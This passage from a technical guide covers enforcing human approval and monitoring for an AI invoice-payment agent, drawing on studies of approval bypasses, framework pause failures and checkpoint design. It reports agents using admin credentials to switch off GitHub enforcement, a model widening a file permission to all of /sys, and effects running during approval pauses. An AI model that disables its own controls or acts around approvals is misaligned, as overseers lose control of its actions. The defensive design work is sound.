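An account name therefore isn't proof of a person if an agent can use the account. At the invoice company, the agent needs an account of its own, and it must have no access to the finance officer's password, logged-in browser or e-mail. The officer should approve payments in a separate application, on a phone or other device that the agent can't control. The application should show the amount and account as the decision point received them, and require a fingerprint or a physical security key. The decision point should accept an approval only from that application, and only if the approver isn't also the person on whose behalf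 the agent requested the payment. (The approval must also be tied to that exact payment, or the agent could use it for another.)

The agent's account must not be able to change the approval rules either. Manji's agents used an account that could administer GitHub's protections, and in the days before 3 October they had switched enforcement off around individual changes. He recommends that agents' credentials give no access to the controls that govern them, and that companies separately record who had the authority to decide and which account submitted the decision. For each approval, the company's log should therefore name the person who decided, the program that submitted the decision and the method that confirmed the person's identity. AWS would add the times of the request and the response.

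These measures can show that the finance officer approved a payment, but not that the officer read the invoice. One of Manji's engineers relied on agents to review changes, then checked their findings and made the decision. The company can let the officer work this way if the log records it, because an auditor will then know that the officer's approval and the monitor's may rest on the same model's reading of the invoice.

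## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

The finance officer can make the right decision about a payment and the company can still send a different one, because the officer judges a request and the money moves in a later step. The payment server may interpret the request differently from the approvers. A name in the request may come to refer to something else. The agent may change an amount, or another part of the agent may act while the officer is still deciding. GhostApproval, a finding published in July 2026, is a reported case of an approval that didn't match the action that followed, though Anthropic disputes it.

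### One description for judging and executing

Every approver judges the canonical form of a payment, which could be a record with fixed fields for the operation, supplier, destination account, currency, amount in cents and invoice number. The translator that produces this record fills in default values where the request omits them, converts each value to a standard notation, and rejects any field that the payment tool doesn't define.

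Suppose the agent copies the amount "1.500" from a German invoice. In German notation that means fifteen hundred euros, but a program that expects English notation reads it as one and a half. If the decision point expects English notation and the payment server expects German, the rule engine approves a payment of 1.50 euros and the server sends 1,500, even though both programs follow their own rules. The translator should therefore refuse any value that doesn't have exactly one possible reading.

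The translation helps only if the payment server works from the canonical record. If the server receives the original text, it has to interpret that text again and may reach a different result. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this problem. It examines the arguments of each tool call for private data that the tool has no permission to receive, and forwards only the version it has checked. If it removes or converts a value, it rechecks the new version against the tool's declared inputs.

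Commands are much harder to translate than payments. The shell, the program that interprets commands, fills in variables, expands abbreviations and starts other programs, so two commands that look different can do the same thing. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) summarises a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands. The study found that 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. The invoice agent uses commands mainly to sort its files, so the company could replace them with a narrow tool that moves a named invoice to a named folder. Calls to that tool would have a simple canonical form.

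### Resolving names and file paths

A canonical record can still contain names, and approvers need to know what each name refers to. A file path may pass through a *symbolic link*, an entry that redirects to another file, so a path that seems to lie inside the agent's own folder can lead to the old scheduled job's payment file. An approver that compares only the text of the path will then judge the wrong file.

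The checkpoint should follow every link in the path before it asks for approval, and describe the file the path leads to. It should keep that file open and, once the write is approved, write to the open file. If it looked up the path again, a link changed in the meantime could send the write somewhere else.

Supplier names raise the same problem, as in the earlier example of changed bank details. The company can avoid it by looking up the account number before the officer decides and putting that number in the record. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language and monitor that do something similar. In its main example, an agent may e-mail a report to Alice once, at the address that a designated directory lookup returns. The monitor stores this address and compares it with the recipient of the proposed message. If a later lookup returns a different or malformed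 address, the monitor discards the stored one and accepts no replacement for the rest of the task. The method still depends on the directory, because a wrong address from the first lookup would go into the policy.

To send the report, the agent in Agenra also passes a *handle* (a reference to a stored result that nobody can change) instead of retyping the text. The software around the tool fetches the value, so the agent can't name the public summary in its request and then submit the private report. The invoice agent could refer to account numbers in the same way.

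An MCP server can also change what a tool does without changing its name. Rashidi relates this to other cases in which software validates something once and then keeps relying on it. A well-designed checkpoint would record the payment tool's version along with its arguments, and require a new judgement if the version changes.

### Time of check and time of use

The *time of check* is when the approvers judge an action, and the *time of use* is when the action takes effect. The two may be milliseconds apart if the approver is a rule engine, but hours apart if it is a finance officer, and the company could remove the supplier from its register in the meantime.

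Rashidi finds this pattern across several areas of research on coding agents. A permission may outlast the subtask that needed it, or a web page may change after a browser agent has planned its next click. *Mind the Gap*, one of the studies in the survey, used 66 tasks to test three remedies: rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that check and act in a single call. Together these reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%. Because two-thirds of the original rate remained, the invoice company shouldn't rely on the agent to notice changes.

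The payment server should instead repeat the quick checks immediately before it contacts the bank, such as whether the supplier is on the register and whether the policy still permits the payment. It doesn't need the officer's approval again unless a fact the officer relied on has changed. A short gap remains because the company can't freeze its register while the bank processes a message, but it lasts milliseconds instead of hours.

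Simultaneous requests create a similar gap even when every check is fast. Suppose the month's budget has 5,000 euros left and the agent requests two payments of 4,000 at once. If the rule engine checks both before it records either, it approves both and the company spends 8,000. Agenra prevents this by subtracting from an allowance before the tool runs. It doesn't restore the allowance if the tool reports a failure, because the call may already have taken effect.

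### Binding an approval to one action

The company can make the officer's approval valid for one exact payment by using a *digest*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256 is a standard method for computing digests, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. A bound approval takes five steps.

1. The decision point fixes the full arguments in canonical form, with every name resolved.
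2. It computes the digest of that record and shows the officer the same record.
3. If the officer approves, it issues a permit that contains the digest, the agent, the session and an expiry time.
4. Just before execution, the payment server computes the digest of the payment it is about to send and compares it with the permit. It compares the agent, session and time as well.
5. The server marks the permit as used and sends the payment.

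In symbols, a permit *p* allows an action *a* only under this condition:

Valid(p, a) = 1 ⇔ H(C(a)) = d ∧ agent(a) = g ∧ session(a) = s ∧ t < e ∧ unused(p)

Here *C*(*a*) is the canonical record of the action, *H* is the digest function, and *t* is the current time. The permit contains the digest *d*, the agent *g*, the session *s* and the expiry time *e*.

Dong and colleagues bind a person's confirmation to the SHA-256 digest of the complete call and to the argument fields that the person approved. Changing any argument cancels the confirmation. They don't describe tying the confirmation to a session, making it expire or limiting it to one use, so those protections have to come from elsewhere. In a small local test, their monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and let through all 3 permitted ones. But the monitor only blocked or permitted calls in that test, so the result is little evidence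 of how well confirmations work.

In Agenra, the system by Shivakumar and colleagues, each permit works only once. It covers the operation, the exact arguments and the stored values they came from. This is stricter than tying approval to a digest of the content, because the agent needs a new approval if it produces an identical summary a second time. Agenra also marks the permit as used before it runs the tool, so the permit can't be reused even if the call fails.

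That rule is inconvenient for payments but sensible. If the connection to the bank breaks, the bank may or may not have received the message, so the server should look up the payment's reference number with the bank before anyone approves another attempt. The server must also check that a permit is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the payment server could both find the permit unused and both pay. The record of used permits must survive a restart, also to prevent duplicate payments.

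### One altered invoice

At 10:00 the officer approves a payment of 4,000 euros for invoice 1182. The canonical record gives the amount as 400000 cents, and the permit expires at noon. At 10:15 the agent reads a follow-up e-mail in which the sender claims that the correct total is 4,900 euros. The agent then requests the payment again with the new amount and the existing permit.

The supplier, account, currency and invoice number are unchanged, and 4,900 euros is still below the rule engine's limit of 5,000. But the amount in the record is now 490000 cents, so the payment server computes a different digest and rejects the payment. The agent can ask for a new approval, and the officer can then compare 4,900 euros with a purchase order for 4,000. If the permit had specified only "pay invoice 1182", the server would have paid the larger sum.

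The other parts of the permit stop different mistakes:

| What reaches the payment server | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,000 euros at 10:20, from the same agent and session | The server pays and marks the permit as used |
| 4,900 euros at 10:20 | The digest differs, so the server refuses |
| 4,000 euros again at 10:30 | The server has already used the permit, so it refuses |
| 4,000 euros at 10:20, requested by a sub-agent | The agent differs, so the server refuses |
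| 4,000 euros at 14:00, with the permit still unused | The permit has expired, so the server refuses |

The server must compute the digest from the values it is about to send to the bank. If it computes the digest from a saved copy of the request but takes the amount from somewhere else, the comparison will succeed even if the amount it sends differs from the approved one.

### Effects below the tool call

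A digest can show that the text of a request hasn't changed, but it doesn't cover all of the request's effects. In the working draft *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) proposes a token that covers the approver, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry, and reports that the token could not constrain effects produced below the tool call.

For the invoice agent, this matters most with commands. The officer might approve a command that runs a sorting script. The digest would confirm that the command hasn't changed, but the script itself may have. The company can add a digest of the script file to the record, but that wouldn't cover other files the script may read or programs it may start.

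Binding works best when a tool's arguments determine nearly all of its effect. For a bank transfer, the account, amount and currency determine most of what happens. The arguments of a command that runs a program don't, so approving the command means little unless something also limits what the program can do. The checks described earlier, on system calls and at the edge of a virtual machine, provide such limits.

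### What an approval pause actually stops

A person needs time to decide, so the harness has to pause while it waits. *Stop Means Stop* examines whether agent frameworks really hold effects back during that time. It sets out what a developer would reasonably expect as a *barrier contract* with four clauses:

- Approval: none of the run's protected effects happens between the pause and the decision.
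- Rejection: an effect that a person has rejected never happens.
- Resumption: each effect happens at most once, even if the framework restarts part of the run.
- Cancellation and timeout: once the caller has learned that the run has stopped, no further effect follows.

No framework formally guarantees all this. The contract comes from function names, documentation, and an issue that one framework's maintainers filed. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which suggests that the whole workflow stops. The paper therefore treats the failures as a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

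The tests use no language model, so they measure only the frameworks. Each test is a very small workflow of ordinary functions. The "effect" is a line that a function adds to a log at the point where a real tool could no longer undo its action. The failure criteria for each test were set in advance.

| Test | Frameworks in which it failed |
|---|---|
| An effect runs in parallel with an approval pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
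| The person then rejects | The same five |
| An effect comes before the pause, and the run resumes afterwards | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |
| The caller cancels while a tool is working | All six, including CrewAI |
| A deadline passes while a tool is working | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval step to test. All five frameworks that do have an approval step before execution failed the first test. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five frameworks represent four independent designs.

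Suppose the invoice agent decides in one turn to pay a supplier and to e-mail the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework runs the two calls as parallel branches. The payment branch waits for the officer's approval, but the e-mail branch sends its message without waiting. If the officer then rejects the payment, the supplier has already been told to expect it.

The officer couldn't prevent this by deciding faster, because the parallel effect finishes in the same step as the pause, before the framework returns control to anyone who could decide. *Stop Means Stop* confirmed this on LangGraph with 1,000 randomly generated workflows. All 577 effects that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 694 effects that depended on the approval or belonged to a later step did.

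When a paused run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted function from its beginning, so any effects that came before the pause happen again. If the function e-mails a supplier and then asks for approval, the supplier gets the e-mail twice. LangGraph's documentation describes this restart. The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI keep a record of completed work, and they passed the test.

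After a cancellation, tools that ran on a separate thread kept running and completed their effects in all five Python frameworks. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style stopped properly in the three frameworks where the paper tested them, but the JavaScript equivalent did not. Whether "cancel" works can depend on how the tool was written. The frameworks differed most in how they handled deadlines. OpenAI's refuses to attach its timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer at least learns about the problem. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished and taken effect.

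Moving to a more robust workflow engine solves only part of this. In the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step, no effects repeated when the workflow resumed. But the parallel effect still ran during the pause, and some effects ran after cancellations and timeouts. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that a waiting branch stops the others, so the paper doesn't count the parallel effect as contradicting documented behavior.

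### How often the failure occurs

Four language models then chose the tool calls for workflows in LangGraph. Each model attempted three tasks 100 times, which makes 1,200 runs in all. An effect happened during the approval pause in 215 of them:

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause, of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

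Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with another call, the effect ran during the pause. Given the framework's behaviour, this failure was nearly certain, because the test workflow always put the approval on one branch and the consequential effect on the other. The experiment therefore measured how often models make such calls together, on tasks the author picked because they tend to produce this pattern.

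The pattern was rare on ordinary benchmark tasks. GPT-4o and a Claude model handled airline and shop cases from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They often looked things up in parallel but usually made changes one at a time. Neither model combined a change with a harmless lookup in any of the 71 turns that included a change. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

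Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend on the task. GPT-4o was also given five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. "Pay this invoice and tell the supplier" has the same form, so the invoice company has more reason to worry than the τ-bench figures suggest. The company also can't count on the next model behaving the same way.

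*Stop Means Stop* found some support outside the laboratory in 13 public bug reports that describe problems with parallel approvals, repeated effects or cancellation. None of the reports describes an effect that happened while somebody was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes only from the tests.

### A gate outside the framework

The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must query before it acts. The tool submits the run's identity, a key that identifies the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then runs its checks in a fixed order.

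1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an effect with the same run and key, it refuses the new request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected that effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect.

These checks cover each of the frameworks' failures. A parallel payment waits for its own decision, and a rejected one stays rejected if the agent submits it again. A function that restarts can't repeat its effect, because SoundGate recognises the key. A tool may keep computing after a cancellation, but it gets no permission to act. The framework still runs its branches in the wrong order, but this only makes the requests arrive early.

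With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. In a separate test on a set of τ-bench cases, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes, adding about a millisecond to each. SoundGate requires complete mediation, which means that every tool must submit its effect and act only after SoundGate releases it.

SoundGate also holds only the effects that somebody has marked as needing approval. In the example of the payment and the e-mail, an unmarked e-mail would still go out while the officer considered the payment. This is deliberate, so that the agent can continue with harmless work during a long wait. To hold the e-mail back, the company has to mark it too, or make the agent send it only after the payment has gone through.

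Developers also need to choose the key carefully. It can name the effect, such as "pay invoice 1182", or be a digest of the canonical arguments. A framework's own call number is convenient, but some frameworks may issue a new number when they restart a function, and then SoundGate can't recognise the repetition. SoundGate compares amounts only if the key depends on them. If the key is "pay invoice 1182", it would treat a resubmitted payment of 4,900 euros as the same effect as the one for 4,000. A digest would make them different effects, so SoundGate could release both payments if the officer approved both.

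Some actions take effect in stages. A card payment may first reserve the money and later collect it, and each stage needs its own key and release. If the officer approves the reservation and rejects the collection, SoundGate doesn't undo the reservation. It also can't recall a payment it has already released to the bank.

The simplest alternative is to run calls one at a time. *Stop Means Stop* argues that if an approval pauses only its own branch, a framework has to make the other effects wait their turn, let them through, or submit them to a component outside its own schedule. Agenra runs calls one at a time. Shivakumar and colleagues assume the same in their formal results, so their proofs don't cover overlapping calls. Their software uses a lock that keeps a second call from starting until the software has processed the first one's result. The lock covers only one running copy of the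 software, so a company with several copies would need a lock that they all share.

The invoice agent has little need for speed, so its harness can make payments and send e-mails one at a time. The payment server should still have its own safeguards, because a later version of the harness may run calls in parallel. It can use the invoice number to detect a repeated payment and the digest to detect an altered one. SoundGate's keys apply only within one run, so the server should also check the accounting system to confirm that the invoice was not paid in an earlier run.

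## Delay, failure and emergency access

The main objection to a single checkpoint is that every protected action depends on it. If it is slow, it delays them all. If it stops, the agent either stops too or carries on unchecked. If its policy contains a mistake, every tool gets the same wrong verdict. Leaving approval to each tool avoids some of these problems, since a fault in the mail tool's check doesn't affect payments. But the objection applies mainly to a checkpoint that is one program on one machine with one set of rules, and a single binding verdict for each action doesn't require any of these.

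### Measured delays

How long a checkpoint takes depends mostly on what it does with each request. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that judges tool calls by written rules. It searches the arguments for 22 patterns typical of attacks, applies the operator's policies, and can hold a call for a person to review. SoundGate, the gate from *Stop Means Stop*, only looks up an effect's status. AgentBouncer does much more, since it sometimes has to consult a language model.

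| System | Test conditions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 1,000 consecutive tool calls, local deployment | Median 8.3 ms per call; 1% took longer than 23.1 ms |
| SoundGate | 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval | Median 1.1 ms per change; at most 3.3 ms |
| SoundGate, saving each release to disk | 128 clients at once on one workstation | 11,984 admissions a second; median 6.9 ms each |
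| AgentBouncer | 85 software tasks without an attack | 47 seconds per task |

The Aegis figure includes the round trip to the gateway, but a gateway in a distant data centre would add travel time.

*Stop Means Stop* reports SoundGate's rate of 12,000 admissions a second only for 128 clients working at once, so the rate doesn't show how long each admission takes. SoundGate saves each release to disk before it replies, so that a crash can't erase the record, and with that many clients one disk write covered about 116 releases on average. A single client that waited for each reply got only 124 admissions a second, with a median delay of 9.7 ms. The 1.1 ms in the customer-service test is too short to include such a write on similar hardware, so it probably comes from a gate that kept its records in memory.

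AgentBouncer lengthened the average task from 60 to 108 seconds. Joos and Pradel measured 3.3 seconds for each model review, so the eight or so reviews in a task account for a little over half of the increase. If the model had reviewed every request, the reviews alone would have taken 25.5 hours per task.

### A task of 200 calls

Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 tool calls to process a month's invoices. At 8.3 ms each, the rule checks add about 1.7 seconds in total. Yuan and colleagues put the usual response time of an agent's model at between 1 and 30 seconds. If each call requires one response, the task lasts at least 200 seconds and the rule checks add less than 1%.

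At an assumed two seconds each, model reviews of all 200 calls would add 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. If the rule engine settles 190 of the calls and the monitor reviews the other 10, the total is about 22 seconds. Reducing the number of model reviews therefore saves the company much more time than making the checkpoint's own code faster.

Human review is slower still. While a person reviews a call in Aegis, the agent's software checks for an answer every two seconds and stops after five minutes. Waiting for the next check alone adds about a second on average, 120 times the median delay of the rule check. Five minutes may suit someone who is watching the agent work, but a finance officer at lunch would miss the request. An invoice due in three weeks can wait until the afternoon, and the agent can process other invoices in the meantime. The company should set the limit according to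 the payment's due date and treat an expired request as refused.

### Failing closed and failing open

A checkpoint that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a company's agents attempt 1,000 protected actions a day, evenly spread, about 30 of the month's 30,000 actions fall in those 43 minutes. The checkpoint holds all 30 if it fails closed and lets them run unchecked if it fails open.

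A held payment goes out an hour late, but an unchecked payment to the wrong account may never be recovered. Failing open also lets an attacker who can overload the checkpoint choose when unchecked actions happen. The estimate of 30 then no longer holds, because it depends on the assumption that actions and outages are independent. Even without an attacker, that assumption is doubtful for the invoice company, because its payments bunch at the end of the month, when the checkpoint is also busiest.

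Failing closed can do harm too. An agent that guards a network may need to disconnect an infected computer immediately, and a refusal would leave the computer connected. So the company should choose whether each kind of effect fails open or closed, and write the choice into the policy. For the invoice agent, payments and changes to bank details should fail closed. Looking up a public exchange rate could fail open, and so could suspending a scheduled payment, because somebody can easily restart it.

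The enforcement point has to carry out this choice without help from the decision point, which may itself have failed. *Stop Means Stop* reports a test in which the tool refused to act both when the gate had never started and after the tester killed it mid-session. After a restart, new work went through, but the gate still refused to repeat an effect it had released before the crash. If the saved record of releases is damaged anywhere except in its last entry, SoundGate won't start until an operator repairs the record. This prolongs the outage, but a gate with an incomplete record could release the same payment twice.

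### One verdict from several machines

The usual remedy for outages is to run two or more copies of the checkpoint. If each copy is unavailable for a fraction *u* of the time, and two copies fail independently, both are down at once for a fraction *u*² of the time. With *u* = 0.001, expected downtime falls from 43 minutes a month to 2.6 seconds.

This assumes that either copy can answer alone. For payments that isn't safe, because two copies that have lost contact could both accept the same single-use permit. A common solution is to run three copies and require a majority to record a release before any of them replies. The group then keeps working with one copy down, and it is unavailable only when at least two are down:

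3u²(1 − u) + u³ ≈ 0.000003

That comes to about 8 seconds a month, still assuming the copies fail independently. The three machines produce a single decision because none of them can release a payment that the majority hasn't recorded.

*Stop Means Stop* tested SoundGate in this arrangement. After the tester killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and blocked a repeat of an effect the first had released. This was a single trial with all three copies on one machine. Copies that are farther apart take longer to answer because they have to exchange messages first. When the tester added a network round trip of 10 ms, the median admission took 21.5 ms and a single client got 26 admissions a second. At the median time, admission would add about 4 seconds over 200 calls.

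### Why copies fail together

Copies of a decision point rarely fail independently, because they run the same software with the same policy and often depend on the same login service or database. Google had such an outage on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers had released new code for Service Control, a program that checks requests against quota policies, one region at a time. The faulty part never ran during that release because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. When such a change arrived, it contained blank fields that the new code couldn't handle. The database copied the change worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

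ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025* (2025) notes that the database was built to copy data between data centres in real time. The feature that kept the regions consistent therefore also spread the fault. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said it would have caught the problem in testing if it had put the new code behind a switch and turned it on gradually.

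Replication helps much less when the copies share even a small cause of failure. If 5% of each copy's downtime comes from faults that stop both copies, those faults alone cause about 2.2 minutes of downtime a month, 50 times the 2.6 seconds expected from independent copies. A third or fourth copy would not reduce the downtime from these shared faults.

The invoice company should introduce policy changes gradually, as careful companies do with code, but exactly one version should decide each action, because copies that work from different policies are no longer one decision point. It can first run a new policy on recorded requests, where its verdicts have no effect, then move its agents to the new version one group at a time and record the version with each verdict. Urgent withdrawals can't wait for this process. If a supplier turns out to be fraudulent, every copy needs the update at once,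 so the company should send changes to the supplier register separately from changes to the rules, and have each copy reject an update with blank fields.

### When every copy is wrong

Replicating the checkpoint doesn't protect against a wrong rule. If somebody types a limit of 50,000 euros instead of 5,000, every copy will approve the same excessive payments. The company needs limits that don't depend on the checkpoint, and these are best enforced by the resource itself. The bank could refuse to pay out more than 20,000 euros a day from the agent's account, and pay only into accounts that two directors have registered. Even if the checkpoint approved everything, the company could then lose at most 20,000 euros a day.

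Someone has to set these limits at the bank by hand. If a program copied them from the company's policy, it would also copy the typing error. The bank's limits should be looser than the checkpoint's, so that they rarely stop a legitimate payment or need to change.

In a post about securing agents on its cloud service, Oracle argues that relying on one checkpoint creates a single point of failure. Its prototype checks every action against both the task the user gave the agent and company policy. Suppose a user who is allowed to read and delete files asks for this month's sales report. If the agent tries to delete the report, the task check blocks it because deletion isn't part of the task. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the task check may allow it, but the policy check blocks it. An action that passes both checks must still satisfy the storage service's own permissions.

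Oracle's argument is an argument against relying on one approver, not against having a single decision point. The decision point can treat both checks as approvers and deny the action if either check does. Oracle's prototype runs both checks in one control layer and applies them to one verified identity, so a fault in that layer or a mistake about the identity can make both go wrong together. Oracle acknowledges that a mistake about identity undermines every later check. The storage service's permissions are more independent because a different program enforces them.

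There is some disagreement over which component should make the final decision. In Oracle's design, the storage service can refuse an action that the control layer has allowed, so a permit doesn't guarantee that the action will happen. This is compatible with a single decision point because the extra check can only refuse actions. Oracle argues from the design and gives no measurements.

### How pressure for speed opens other routes

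A slow or unreliable checkpoint gives staff a reason to create alternative routes, usually with good intentions.

Remembering approvals is the easiest way to save time. AgentBouncer remembers them only for the current task, but its model can extend a permission to a whole folder. In one test run, the model allowed a harmless search to read one system file and extended the permission to everything in /sys, so a malicious tool could later read a different file there without review. Joos and Pradel also acknowledge that a remembered permission to run a script stays valid after the script changes, although any new kind of access by the script still needs approval. It is safer to remember a permission only for the exact file, along with a digest of its contents.

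Wang (2026) warns in *ZeroGate* that a fallback hidden in ordinary retry code defeats the checkpoint. For example, after an outage, a developer may add a few lines that send a payment directly if the checkpoint hasn't answered three requests. The code now fails open, even though the written policy still requires payments to fail closed. An auditor should read the code that runs when a request for a verdict times out. If the payment server requires a permit for every payment, such a fallback produces an error instead of an unapproved payment.

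Reviewers grant blanket permissions when they are overworked. A finance officer with 60 requests a day may be tempted to approve every payment under 1,000 euros for the rest of the month. The company may reasonably exempt small payments from the officer's review, but it should write the exemption into the policy, where an auditor can find it and the supplier register and the monitor still apply, instead of giving the agent a month-long permit.

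A fast path that lets supposedly harmless actions skip the slower approvers can cause the same problem, because it is only as reliable as whatever classifies those actions as harmless.

### A fast path that keeps the original authority

ZeroGate makes the last step faster without skipping any approver. An approval service reviews an exact action in advance and signs a short-lived pass for it, much like the bound permit described earlier. A local gate later checks the pass against the action that trusted software is about to send, the budget and the gate's own copy of the policy version. In one database transaction, the gate marks the pass as used, deducts from the budget and writes a receipt. The action may go ahead only after that.

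Wang describes how authority may only shrink along the way:

E(t) ⊆ G ⊆ R

*R* is the set of actions that the agent's task requests, *G* is the set that the authoriser grants, and E(t) is the set that the gate will still release at time *t*. In Wang's example, a task requests refunds of up to 100 units, and the policy grants up to 60. A pass for a refund of 40 doesn't cover a refund of 30, even though the grant does, so the agent has to obtain a new pass.

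An early approval is only as good as a fresh one if nothing relevant has changed. In slightly simplified form, Wang assumes that a fresh review would allow action *a* exactly when two conditions hold:

Allow(a) ⇔ K(C(a), π(w)) ∧ V(a, w, s)

Here C(*a*) is the action's canonical form, *w* is the state of the world, π(*w*) is the set of facts on which the approval depends, and *s* is the record of used passes and budgets. The approval service establishes *K* in advance, and the gate checks *V* just before the action runs. The result for *K* remains valid only while π(*w*) stays the same. If the company drops a supplier at 11:00, a pass issued at 9:00 should no longer work, but the gate will refuse it only if the change has reached its local copy. ZeroGate does not deliver such updates automatically. Wang also requires that the approval was sound, that π(*w*) includes every relevant fact, and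 that the software reports the action faithfully.

Wang tested ZeroGate with 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. Half requested approval at the last moment, and the other half already had it from the same service. The table shows the delay that 95% of writes stayed within, measured from when a worker program received the action until the gate released it. It also shows the average time for the whole process, including preparation and waiting.

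| Workers | Last step, approval on demand | Last step, prepared | Whole process, on demand | Whole process, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparation shortened the last step in every case but lengthened the whole process, because prepared actions waited in batches. It therefore helps only when the agent would have to wait anyway. For example, it suits a payment that the officer approves on Monday for release on Friday, but not an e-mail whose text depends on the last reply, because the officer can't approve the text before it is written. Wang tested a single deployment with an automatic approval service, so the tests don't measure how long a person would take.

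A prepared pass should also let work continue if the approval service fails briefly, because the gate can check the pass's signature without contacting the service. The gate's own database is still a point of failure, and running separate copies of it would allow the same pass to be used once at each copy.

### Emergency access

Some payments can't wait for the checkpoint to recover. Wang accepts that an emergency path can be legitimate if it has separately authenticated authority, an explicit scope and a record of its use. A fallback in retry code has none of these, since it lets the agent's ordinary credential work without a permit when nobody has decided that there is an emergency.

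At the invoice company, only people should have emergency access. Two directors could each hold a security key for the bank's website, and the bank could require both keys for an emergency payment. The keys shouldn't depend on the company's login service, which may have failed along with the checkpoint. The bank can limit emergency payments to registered suppliers and 10,000 euros a day. The agent can list urgent invoices but, as with ordinary approvals, it must have no way to act as a director.

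If the checkpoint keeps the company's only log, that log won't include payments made while the checkpoint is down, so the company should rely on the bank's log and have the directors write down the reason for each payment. Somebody must enter these emergency payments in the accounting system before the agent starts work again. Otherwise the agent will see the same invoices listed as unpaid and request the payments again, and the checkpoint may well approve them.

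Few outages would justify emergency access. Most suppliers give a company weeks to pay, and a checkpoint with 99.9% availability is down for less than an hour a month. If the directors use their keys every week, the company should repair the checkpoint or relax a rule that is too strict. It should still rehearse the emergency procedure once or twice a year with a small payment, because lost keys and expired registrations are easier to replace before an emergency.

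## Testing whether the checkpoint can be avoided

After the changes described so far, the invoice company's plan shows no way to pay a supplier without a verdict. An auditor still has to find out whether the running system matches the plan. Since sound verdicts on past payments are no evidence of this, the auditor has to look for payments that avoided the checkpoint and try to cause some:

1. Search the code for operations that can produce a protected effect without a verdict.
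2. Attempt a protected action directly, with the access that the agent really has.
3. Stop the checkpoint and see whether anything still takes effect.
4. Repeat both tests for background workers, retries and sub-agents.
5. Compare the resource's own records with the approval log.
6. Do all of this again after each new tool or release.

A test that gets around the checkpoint moves money, so the auditor should do most of this testing in a copy of the system connected to a test account at the bank. The copy needs the same jobs, permissions and network rules as the real system. Otherwise, the auditor could report a route that the real system lacks or miss one that it has.

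Each test also needs a control. If an attempted payment fails, the cause may be the checkpoint or a mistake in the test. The auditor can tell these apart by removing the protection in the copy and confirming that the same attempt then succeeds. *Metis* reports such an experiment on a sub-agent. With a permission check and a shortened list of tools in place, the sub-agent couldn't carry out a forbidden action or see five tools it wasn't supposed to have. With both protections removed, the action succeeded and all five tools were visible. The test ran once in each condition, and because both protections were removed together, it doesn't show which of them stopped the action.

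### Searching the code

The auditor uses the code to carry out the backward search from the bank, described earlier. They follow the callers of every function that can cause a payment and check whether all the callers obtain a verdict first.

This search produces candidates, some of which will turn out to be harmless, like the old methods in Zeph that looked open but returned an error. It also misses routes. Like a linter, it can miss calls that the program chooses while running, and it can't cover plugins installed later or scripts the agent hasn't written yet. Scheduled tasks, file permissions and forgotten credentials often aren't in the code.

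Good design can narrow the search. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a checkpoint inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. The function that calls tools is private to its package, so the compiler rejects any call to it from outside. The auditor then has to search only that package for callers that skip the check.

The automated tests that run whenever a developer changes the code do little to show whether the checkpoint can be avoided. They confirm that the code is well formed and gives the expected output for chosen inputs, but they don't verify that a list of permissions covers every execution path (Kwon, 2026, *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*).

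Kwon also tested whether a language model could review such code. A quality engineer read five files from AI agent projects, most of them code that controls permissions, and recorded eight issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same files. With a structured procedure, it fully matched two of the eight and partly matched three more. With a short prompt, it fully matched none and partly matched four. This difference nearly disappeared when the test was repeated with separate sessions and blind scoring. The structured procedure then fully matched 6 of 24 issues, and the short prompt matched 5.

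The model reported almost fifty defects with each method in the first experiment. Three of the engineer's eight issues concerned the layout and completeness of a document, so the study provides little evidence about missing checks in particular. It does suggest that an auditor can use a model to add candidates to the list but shouldn't assume a file is safe because the model reported nothing in it.

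### Attempting a protected action directly

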